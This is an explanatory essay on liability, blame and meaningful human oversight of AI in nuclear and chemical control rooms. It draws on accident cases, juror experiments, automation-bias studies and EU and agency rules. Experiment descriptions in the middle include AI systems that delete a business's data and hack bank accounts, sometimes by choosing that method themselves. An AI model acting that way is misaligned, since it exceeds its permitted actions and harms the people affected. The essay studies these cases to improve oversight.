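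Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give reasons to worry if people can often excuse themselves. People then have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Victims may also have nobody to be angry at, which can encourage a search for scapegoats.

The law deals with the first two worries fairly well at a hazardous plant. Königs's doubt therefore seems justified for accidents that nobody could have foreseen. Tigard's reply is less reassuring, because a company can have several ways of holding people responsible and use none of them. The greater danger in practice is that a company calls an accident unforeseeable when it had not assigned anyone to foresee it.

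### Why the company remains liable

Matthias thought the responsibility gap threatened legal liability as well as blame. But much of the law that applies to hazardous plants does not depend on finding a blameworthy individual. The operator of a nuclear plant must compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault. Prosecutors bringing a case against a company under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act do not need to name a guilty individual either.

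Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for harm caused by an employee's fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, above which one defendant can be required to pay all the damages. A company that persuaded a jury to blame its operator instead of its AI would therefore gain little in a civil case.

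Nguyen and colleagues note that lawyers could treat an AI like an employee, whose faults count as the employer's, or like a product. The European Union has chosen to treat AI as a product, and is applying strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence, to AI products released on or after 9 December 2026.

Criminal law has had more trouble when many people share the fault. In 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against its owner collapsed in 1990 because the law then held a company guilty only if a senior individual was also guilty. Parliament removed this requirement in 2007. A company now commits corporate manslaughter if the way it organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty, and its senior management played a substantial part in the breach.

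The company may have a good defence to criminal charges if it took every reasonably practicable precaution and the AI failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. A plant that skipped the clamp could not use this defence. If the defence succeeded, the philosophers' gap would also be a gap in the criminal law, although victims could still receive compensation.

### Will the blame fall on the operator or the company?

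Someone can be blamed for a failure even when nobody deserves the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology instead, because the blame falls on the nearest person, who had little control over the system.

The rival prediction is that the duty holder will end up accountable. Many people in industry take this for granted. At a panel reported in HSE Review's *AI and accountability at Intersec 2026*, the safety specialist Waddah Ghanem said, "We delegate responsibility, but we do not delegate accountability."

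Elish's main nuclear example is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, and the cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium in the core melted.

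Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish argues that this understated the responsibility of the plant's designers and managers. No instrument in the control room directly showed how much water covered the core. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. The clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

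The press coverage supports Elish's case, but the findings of the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny support it much less. Elish quotes the commission's view that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The next sentence of the commission's report says that those failures were also management's and the regulator's. The commission found that the operators' actions had made the accident serious, but it explained those actions by poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It also found that 13 months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators might wrongly turn off the emergency cooling, as a crew at another plant had done, but no new instructions had followed. The commission believed that an accident like this one was bound to happen eventually.

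Elish acknowledges that the commission described systemic problems, but the quotation makes the commission seem harsher on the operators than it was. The formal penalties also went to the company that ran the plant, Metropolitan Edison, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined $155,000.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points to Chernobyl as another case in which operators absorbed much of the blame. A Soviet court convicted plant staff after the 1986 disaster, but they included the director and chief engineer, who were not the people closest to the controls. The reactor's designers largely escaped blame at first, but in 1992 international experts revised their original account and put more weight on the design.

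The best support for Elish's argument is a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to monitor a car that rarely needed intervention.

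The two predictions are compatible because they concern different kinds of blame. A newspaper can blame the operator while a court fines the company. When the law names a duty holder, as it does for reactors and large chemical plants, formal accountability tends to fall on that duty holder. For example, all five defendants convicted in 2010 over the Buncefield explosion were companies. Test drivers had no legally named duty holder to protect them. An operator at a chemical plant may still lose a job or a reputation over an AI's mistake, because the duty holder's legal duty does not prevent unfair discipline.

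### How observers share the blame

In the newest experiment, published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each considered two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a chatbot that deleted a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, its deployer (the company that put it into service) and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

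About 36% blamed the AI at least a little in the first round. Three of them began by assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but then treated the AI's share very differently.

| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all of it to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Cut the deployer's share | 25% | 30% | 45% |

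In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received at least some of the AI's share of the blame. Much of this was rescaling, as in the table's second row, but in 26 of 95 judgements the victim or the user received more than rescaling would explain.

This gives Elish's prediction some support, but the users in these cases did not work for the deployer. Plant operators usually do, so vicarious liability would make the company responsible for their share of the blame. Blame that shifts to the victim is more worrying. An injured contractor could receive less money because jurors assigned the AI's share of the blame to the contractor when they had no one else to assign it to.

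*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, April 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a harmful mistake by a two-member team at a bank, with nothing to indicate which member had caused it. They gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being the human themselves. This seems to be because they saw the AI as having less freedom to act. The experiments compared two kinds of team, so they cannot show whether the bank would have escaped blame.

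The results reverse when the AI has obviously made the decision. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts to make money for its user. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, participants gave the user a blame score of 87 out of 100 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen the method, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Letting the AI choose the goal too made little further difference. In another experiment, including the developer in the story lowered participants' ratings of the user as a cause, but not their ratings of the AI.

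These results suggest that observers at a plant will mostly blame an operator who follows an AI adviser, and will blame the operator less if an autonomous controller acts. They also suggest that an investigation which never mentions the developer or the managers will make the operator look guiltier.

Two older findings help predict what excuses observers will accept. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people punished decision-makers no less for following human advice than for following AI advice. "The AI told me to" may therefore be about as good an excuse as "a colleague told me to". Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people held users of driverless cars responsible because they expected the users to foresee the consequences, not because they thought the users had more control. By that reasoning, managers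 who had read the test results should look more responsible than the operator on shift.

These participants all judged short stories with a few characters. A real investigation takes months and can consider as many parties as necessary, which is probably why the Kemeny Commission was fairer to the operators than the newspapers were.

### Whether accountability makes people more careful

People might check an AI's advice more carefully if they expect to answer for their decisions. The main evidence comes from research by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues using a simple flight simulator. Participants tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position, and some had an automated aid that announced what to do.

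In an experiment with 80 students that Skitka describes in *Automation*, an automated aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used this kind of task to test accountability by having some participants justify their strategies and results afterwards. Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that these participants made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. Accountability reduced automation bias when participants had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to justify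 only another part of the task, such as speed.

Holding operators accountable mainly for production is unlikely to make them check the AI more carefully. Asking them for an explanation only when they reject the AI's advice is also unlikely to help, because it holds them accountable for disagreeing with the AI rather than for whether their decisions are right.

Professional pilots were harder to influence. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, imposing accountability made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may tend to feel accountable. Stein says the student experiment shows that personal accountability protects people better than following procedures. The pilot study fits that conclusion more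 closely, because the students' accountability came from the experimenters.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two earlier experiments on accountability and automation, both with an experimenter in the room. Wilkins told half of 40 participants that they would be interviewed after a computer game, and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups played differently even though no authority figure was present, but telling the second group that nobody was collecting data could also have changed how they played. Nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts.

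Well-chosen rewards can also help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, found that incentives that adapted to the situation reduced over-reliance on AI and improved results. Fixed incentives led people to pursue the reward in ways that worsened their performance, so a bonus for every rejected recommendation would probably produce many pointless rejections.

Accountability weakens when people share it. Cummings suggests that people can treat a computer as another member of the group and pass some of their responsibility to it. Stein describes how each reviewer of an AI's output can assume that somebody else has checked it, so that nobody does. Stein recommends naming one person who is responsible for each judgement. If that person lacks the time, information or authority to reach a different judgement from the AI's, the company has only chosen in advance whom to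 blame.

### Finding out who knew what

After an accident, investigators need to reconstruct what each person knew and could have done at the time, and a log of the AI's outputs provides only part of that information.

| What investigators need to establish | Records they need |
|---|---|
| What the operator saw | Advice, alarms and readings as displayed, with times |
| What the AI did | Its inputs, outputs and discarded values, the exact model version and its settings |
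| Whether the operator could have acted in time | Times of each alarm and action, and the crew's results in the simulator |
| What managers knew | Test results, earlier failures, objections, and who approved the AI, its limits and each update |
| What the vendor knew | Known weaknesses, gaps in the training data, and faults reported by other customers |

The model version matters because investigators can rerun the same model on the saved inputs and see whether it gives the same answer. They can then change one input at a time. If correcting a faulty pressure reading corrects the advice, the sensor was the main problem. If the advice stays wrong, the fault is more likely to be in the model. This does not work if the vendor has replaced the model and kept no copy. A large language model may also answer differently the second time, so the company has to save its original output.

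Clock errors can make an operator look at fault when they did nothing wrong. Suppose the protection system records an alarm at 02:14:30, and the display system records that the operator accepted the AI's advice at 02:14:50. The operator seems to have ignored the alarm. But if the display's clock is 40 seconds fast, they accepted the advice at 02:14:10, 20 seconds before the alarm. If the display's clock is slow, the records could hide a real mistake. The company should therefore synchronise its clocks and record any error in them.

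Limited storage is rarely a good excuse for missing data, since fifty readings a second, at eight bytes each, take up about 13 gigabytes a year. Keeping the records trustworthy is harder. They should go to a store that the vendor, the operators and their managers cannot edit, since all of them may have something to hide.

Overrides can show what managers should have known. For example, operators might reject the same nitrogen recommendation 12 times in three months, with a separate gauge proving them right each time. If an operator then accepts it and the tank bursts, the earlier rejections are strong evidence against whoever received reports of them and left the AI running. Stein recommends tracking how often people accept, change or dispute an AI's output, and how many planted errors they catch. If people disagree with the AI less often, it may have improved, but if they also catch fewer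 planted errors, they have more likely stopped checking.

Investigators who know that an accident followed can still misread the records. A fairer test is to put other experienced operators in a simulator, show them exactly what the original operator saw, and not tell them about the accident. If eight out of ten accept the same advice, replacing the operator would not have made the plant much safer, and investigators should look more closely at the people who designed, bought and approved the system. If only one in ten accepts it, they should look more closely at the operator's decision.

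Logging also changes how people behave. If managers question operators about every override but never about an acceptance, operators will learn that agreeing with the AI is safest for their careers. Managers should review a sample of both, including cases where nothing went wrong. They should also tell operators in advance who can see the records and when the company may use them for discipline.

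## When human approval amounts to control

A log may record that an operator accepted an AI's advice at 02:14, but the entry looks the same whether the operator checked a second gauge or pressed the button without reading the advice. Companies and lawmakers often treat such an approval as proof that a human is in control, but whether it prevents accidents depends on what the operator knew and could do at the time.

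### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human control* (2021) summarises them. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or works with the system must properly understand, both technically and morally, its capabilities and possible effects.

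Tracking depends on what the system would do if the reasons changed. Suppose an AI controls the nitrogen flow to the methanol tank, and a maintenance crew starts work beside the tank's vent. Methanol vapour is toxic, so there is now a good reason to keep the pressure well below the point at which the vent opens. A controller that reads only the tank's instruments cannot respond to that reason. Engineers can test this in a simulator by adding a maintenance permit, keeping every reading the same, and seeing whether the controller's output changes. If it does not, they need an interlock or a rule that switches the AI off during such work.

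*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a system can respond to immediate reasons but not to longer-term ones. CNSC, ONR and NRC give an example that fits, though they don't use these terms. An AI analyses maintenance data for a reactor's turbine and identifies jobs the plant could skip. Skipping them saves work, as intended, but the turbine may then trip unnecessarily more often, which can trip the reactor and put extra demand on its safety systems. A manager who approved the cuts one at a time might find each one reasonable.

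*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also describes an argument that the system should respond to the reasons people ought to have, which may differ from the ones that motivate them. A controller that maximises output because a manager's bonus depends on it does what the manager wants, but the plant is not under meaningful human control.

The tracing condition builds on work by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), they required people to understand and accept the mechanism behind their own moral decisions. At a plant, somebody therefore has to understand and accept the job of answering for the AI. An operator who learns only after an accident that they were the "human overseer" never accepted that job. Requiring only one such person is a low bar, because that person could be a vendor's engineer who has never visited the site. A duty holder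 should want that person on its own staff, because it cannot hand its legal duty to the vendor.

By these conditions, a system can be under human control without anyone approving its actions. For example, operators cannot veto an automatic trip, but the trip responds to a good reason for shutting down, and an engineer at the plant can understand it and answer for it. Conversely, an operator may approve every recommendation from an AI adviser without being able to judge any of them.

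### Five tests for a control room

The two conditions are too abstract for an inspector to check. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), offers a more practical list. It adopts four requirements from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the power to override the system, and intentions that suit the role. The following tests adapt these ideas to a control room.

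| Test | What the company should ask | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Can the operator check the advice and refuse it before it does harm? | The check takes three minutes and the tank allows two |
| Independent information | Can the operator see evidence that does not come from the AI or its sensors? | The adviser and the pressure display share one sensor |
| Competence | Could the operator find the right action without the AI? | The operator has only ever followed the adviser |
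| Authority | Can the operator refuse without asking anyone, and take a safe action instead? | Refusing requires a call to a manager who is asleep |
| Freedom from penalty | What happened to the last person who refused advice that turned out to be right? | They lost a bonus |

An approval must meet all five conditions to amount to control. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

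Formal authority to override an algorithm has little effect if managers discourage people from using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Staff could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

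Suppose that refusing advice leads to a safe but costly shutdown, and that the operator puts the probability that the advice is wrong at *p*. As before, *W* is the harm from acting on wrong advice and *R* the harm from rejecting right advice. The company should want the operator to refuse whenever *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, or whenever *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *W*). If *W* is ten times *R*, the operator should refuse if the chance that the advice is wrong is above about 9%.

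The operator also faces personal consequences. If a needless shutdown would get them into three times as much trouble as following mistaken AI advice, they protect themselves best by refusing only when *p* is above 75%. When *p* is between 9% and 75%, the operator is better off accepting advice that the company should want them to refuse. The company can close this gap by changing how it treats refusals, without changing the AI.

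### An adviser in an alarm flood

Suppose a cooling failure sets off 40 alarms in ten minutes, and an AI adviser recommends one action. The operator has an average of 15 seconds per alarm and will probably welcome the advice, but has almost no time to check it. An operator who is asked to approve the action is then responsible for a judgement they cannot make.

The company could make the check small enough for operators to actually do. The panel might show the recommended action beside the one independent reading that could prove it wrong. An operator can look at one gauge during a flood, and the company can measure how often operators do. If even this takes too long, the company could follow the EDPS's advice to treat a system as if it were operating autonomously where people rely heavily on its recommendations. An AI that advises would then need the same fixed limits as one that controls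 the facility, even if a person presses the button.

Experience on quiet shifts can also mislead operators about how far to trust warnings during an upset. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, advises companies to compare an AI's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose an AI detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks where nothing is wrong. If one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, only about 9% of its warnings are genuine, and operators will learn to dismiss them. During an upset, when perhaps half of the checks involve a real fault, 99% of the same AI's warnings are genuine. Training should therefore include warnings during upsets as well as ordinary days.

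### A controller that acts every few seconds

A controller that adjusts a valve every five seconds makes 8,640 adjustments in a 12-hour shift. Nobody can approve each one, and there would be little point in trying, because the danger comes from many small adjustments in the same wrong direction. With 40 m³ of gas in the methanol tank, five seconds at the highest permitted nitrogen flow raises the pressure by only about 11 Pa.

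People therefore exercise most of their control over such a system before the shift begins, when engineers set its limits and somebody approves them. The five tests apply to those people too. An engineer who has one afternoon to approve a new model, with only the vendor's test results, fails the tests of time and independent information.

The operator still makes some real decisions, such as whether to switch the controller on and when to take over. CISA warns that problems with an AI that influences control directly can escalate before operators notice. It suggests adding points where a person has to intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. For the tank, a separate pressure sensor could trigger the hand-back described earlier, with the flow held steady. The operator would then have enough time to make one decision, instead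 of facing thousands with too little time for each.

### A remote supervisor of several units

Suppose one person supervises six plant units from another city, and each unit's AI sends ten requests for approval an hour. The supervisor has one minute for each request and no time for anything else. The company could reduce the number of requests by setting firm limits for each AI and requiring approval only for actions outside them.

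Distance also removes some of the supervisor's independent information. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. Someone standing near a pump may hear that it is failing, but a remote supervisor sees only what the instruments measure and the network transmits. If the AI selects what appears on the screen, the supervisor has even less to check the AI's output against. The company could send some readings over a separate link and have somebody on site to look at the equipment.

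Some systems act unless a human supervisor vetoes the action within a set time. If the connection fails, nobody can veto anything, and the system becomes fully autonomous even though nobody decided that it should. A remote unit should therefore treat a missing response as a refusal and move to a state that is safe without further instructions. The supervisor must also be able to order a shutdown without first persuading a production manager at the site.

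### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on human oversight of AI, but its main duties are not yet in force. It divides them between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. At a plant, the deployer would normally be the duty holder. These duties apply only to "high-risk" systems.

The European Commission publishes the current text online. Under *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that overseers can:

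- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state.

Under *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

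The AI Act's requirement to make operators aware of automation bias may achieve little, because a warning does not give them a second sensor or more time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement would be hard to enforce.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A system already in service when the duties start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.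 A power company could therefore avoid the duties for years by installing an AI before they apply and not significantly changing its design.

The 2026 regulation also changed the definition of a safety component, which largely decides whether an AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or user assistance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the classification by describing a dangerous controller as an optimiser.

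Even so, many AI systems that advise control-room operators may fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers to guidelines still in draft, covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not name refineries or chemical plants, though some of their AI might be covered as part of regulated equipment. A safety component in a reactor's operation could qualify because the reactor supplies electricity. But in one example, the Commission excludes an AI that warns a grid control centre about coming outages, because the operator decides what to do and a false warning does not cause an outage.

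That reasoning works for false warnings but not for missed ones, which matter if operators have come to wait for the AI to warn them. The Commission's examples are also hard to reconcile. It treats an AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when the AI supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not when an operator checks the anomalies and the AI only "enriches" the decision. An AI that advises operators in a power station's control room could fit either description.

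The 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC covers nuclear uses of AI, but it is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. It sorts AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious their failure would be. When failure could be serious, it distinguishes systems whose output people can verify before anyone acts on it from systems whose output they can't verify in a reasonable time. If people can't verify the output in time, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to deal with its failures. This is a better dividing line than whether a person presses "accept", because it depends on whether the person can check the AI's output.

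CISA's guidance, written by nine agencies from seven countries, is also voluntary. It covers operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment, so it applies to refineries and chemical plants as well as power stations. It states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It also advises companies to limit AI control without a human in the loop, partly because of delays. Waiting for a human would make the delays worse for a controller that acts every few seconds, so the advice makes more sense for slower decisions.

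| Test | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | CNSC, ONR and NRC | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum time to respond | Separates outputs that people can verify in time from those they cannot | Warns that problems can escalate before operators notice |
| Independent information | People must be able to interpret the output; no separate source required | Notes that operators use alternate instruments to spot faults | Train staff to check output against other sensors |
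| Competence | Competence and training required | Consider minimum qualifications and training on AI failures | Maintain manual skills and train staff to judge outputs |
| Authority | Overseers must have authority and be able to override or stop the AI | Consider how people intervene and take control | Give operators control over disabling AI features |
| Freedom from penalty | Not addressed directly | Not addressed directly | Not addressed directly |

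The omission in the last row is serious because a company could comply with all three texts and still discipline an operator for shutting down a plant against the AI's advice. The EDPS is clearer on this point, saying that operators can exercise real choice only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system.

### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that, according to the great majority of the evidence, people cannot provide the protection these policies expect of them. He also argues that because everyone assumes they can, the policies create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm their algorithms cause.

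If Green is right, a weak oversight rule could be worse than none, because an agency can buy a flawed algorithm on the assumption that a person will catch the errors, and then blame that person for missing them. Without an overseer, the agency would have to show that the algorithm was good enough to use. According to the EDPS, this happened with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its suppliers assumed that doctors would catch its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

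The Commission's grid example raises the same concern. An AI system that advises is not subject to the strictest duties, partly because an operator makes the final decision, but nobody has to show that the operator can tell when the system is wrong.

One reply is that control rooms differ from the government offices Green was writing about. Operators train on simulators, often find out within minutes whether an action worked, and are backed up by a protection system. The West Point cadets also showed that people who are good at a task may resist much of the wrong advice they receive. These are reasonable grounds to expect licensed operators to do better than welfare officials, but no one has tested whether they do.

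Even an imperfect check by an operator may be worth having, provided the operator does not reject too much good advice. That is a reason to keep the operator, but not to assume that the operator makes a poor AI safe.

The best reply accepts most of Green's criticism and requires companies to test oversight before they rely on it. Green proposes a similar remedy, in which an institution must justify its use of an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before deployment. Nuclear licensees already have to justify their safety arrangements to a regulator, so adding evidence about oversight would be a smaller change for them than for a welfare office.

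Such a test may need only a few dozen simulated errors. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its operators miss no more than one in ten of an AI's serious errors. They would have to catch 29 simulated errors out of 29, because operators who missed one in ten would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If the company allows one miss, it needs 46 trials. To show only that operators catch at least half of the errors, five out of five is enough. Different crews should face different errors, and crews will probably still do better in the test than in real operation. But if crews miss four of the first ten errors, the company already knows that it cannot count on their approval.

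### What a duty holder can do

Simulator drills with deliberately wrong advice have the best support, which comes from the aviation training described earlier. Airport security does something similar on the job with threat image projection, software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A facility could do this with weld images, because somebody can remove the fake defect before anyone acts on it. It should not insert false advice in a live control room, where an operator might follow it.

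The case for scheduled manual operation rests mainly on Bainbridge's reasoning and a similar warning from CISA about lost manual skills. The simulator tests of hand-back times described earlier can show how much practice is enough.

Reviews of overrides are useful only if they check which of the AI's recommendations were right, as well as how often operators agreed with them. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the police were checking the recommendations. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Operators who reject exactly those 50 have the same 95% agreement rate as operators who reject 50 at random and catch, on average, only 2.5 of the wrong ones.

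The evidence for protecting people who refuse is indirect. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring and lending, some with AI recommendations. The professionals were no more likely to follow a fair AI than a biased one, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Operators who believe the company cares most about production will probably act on that belief too. The company could promise in writing not to discipline anyone who, in good faith, refuses the AI's advice and puts the plant in a safe state, even if the advice turns out to be right. Operators will believe this promise once they have seen the company keep it after an expensive shutdown.

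Each delegation should also have a named owner at the company, recorded in the document that sets out the AI's limits. This follows from the tracing condition, and CISA recommends clear roles to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. The owner needs to understand the AI and the plant, have time to read the override reviews, and be able to withdraw the AI's permission without asking the people who benefit from it. The EDPS describes a proposal to rotate overseers so they do not grow too close to the organisation they check. In a plant, it would be better to rotate the auditor and keep the owner, because the owner's knowledge takes years to build.

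Staff cuts can undermine human control. A company may justify an AI by the operators it replaces, while its safety analysis relies on the same operators to catch the AI's mistakes. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest considering how to maintain minimum qualifications and enough backup staff for jobs that AI supports. No experiment gives a safe crew size, but before removing any posts, the company can test the smaller crew in a simulator on the worst shared fault, with the AI switched off. If the crew can cope only when the AI is working, the AI has become part of the plant's safety equipment, and the company has to justify it to the standard for that equipment.
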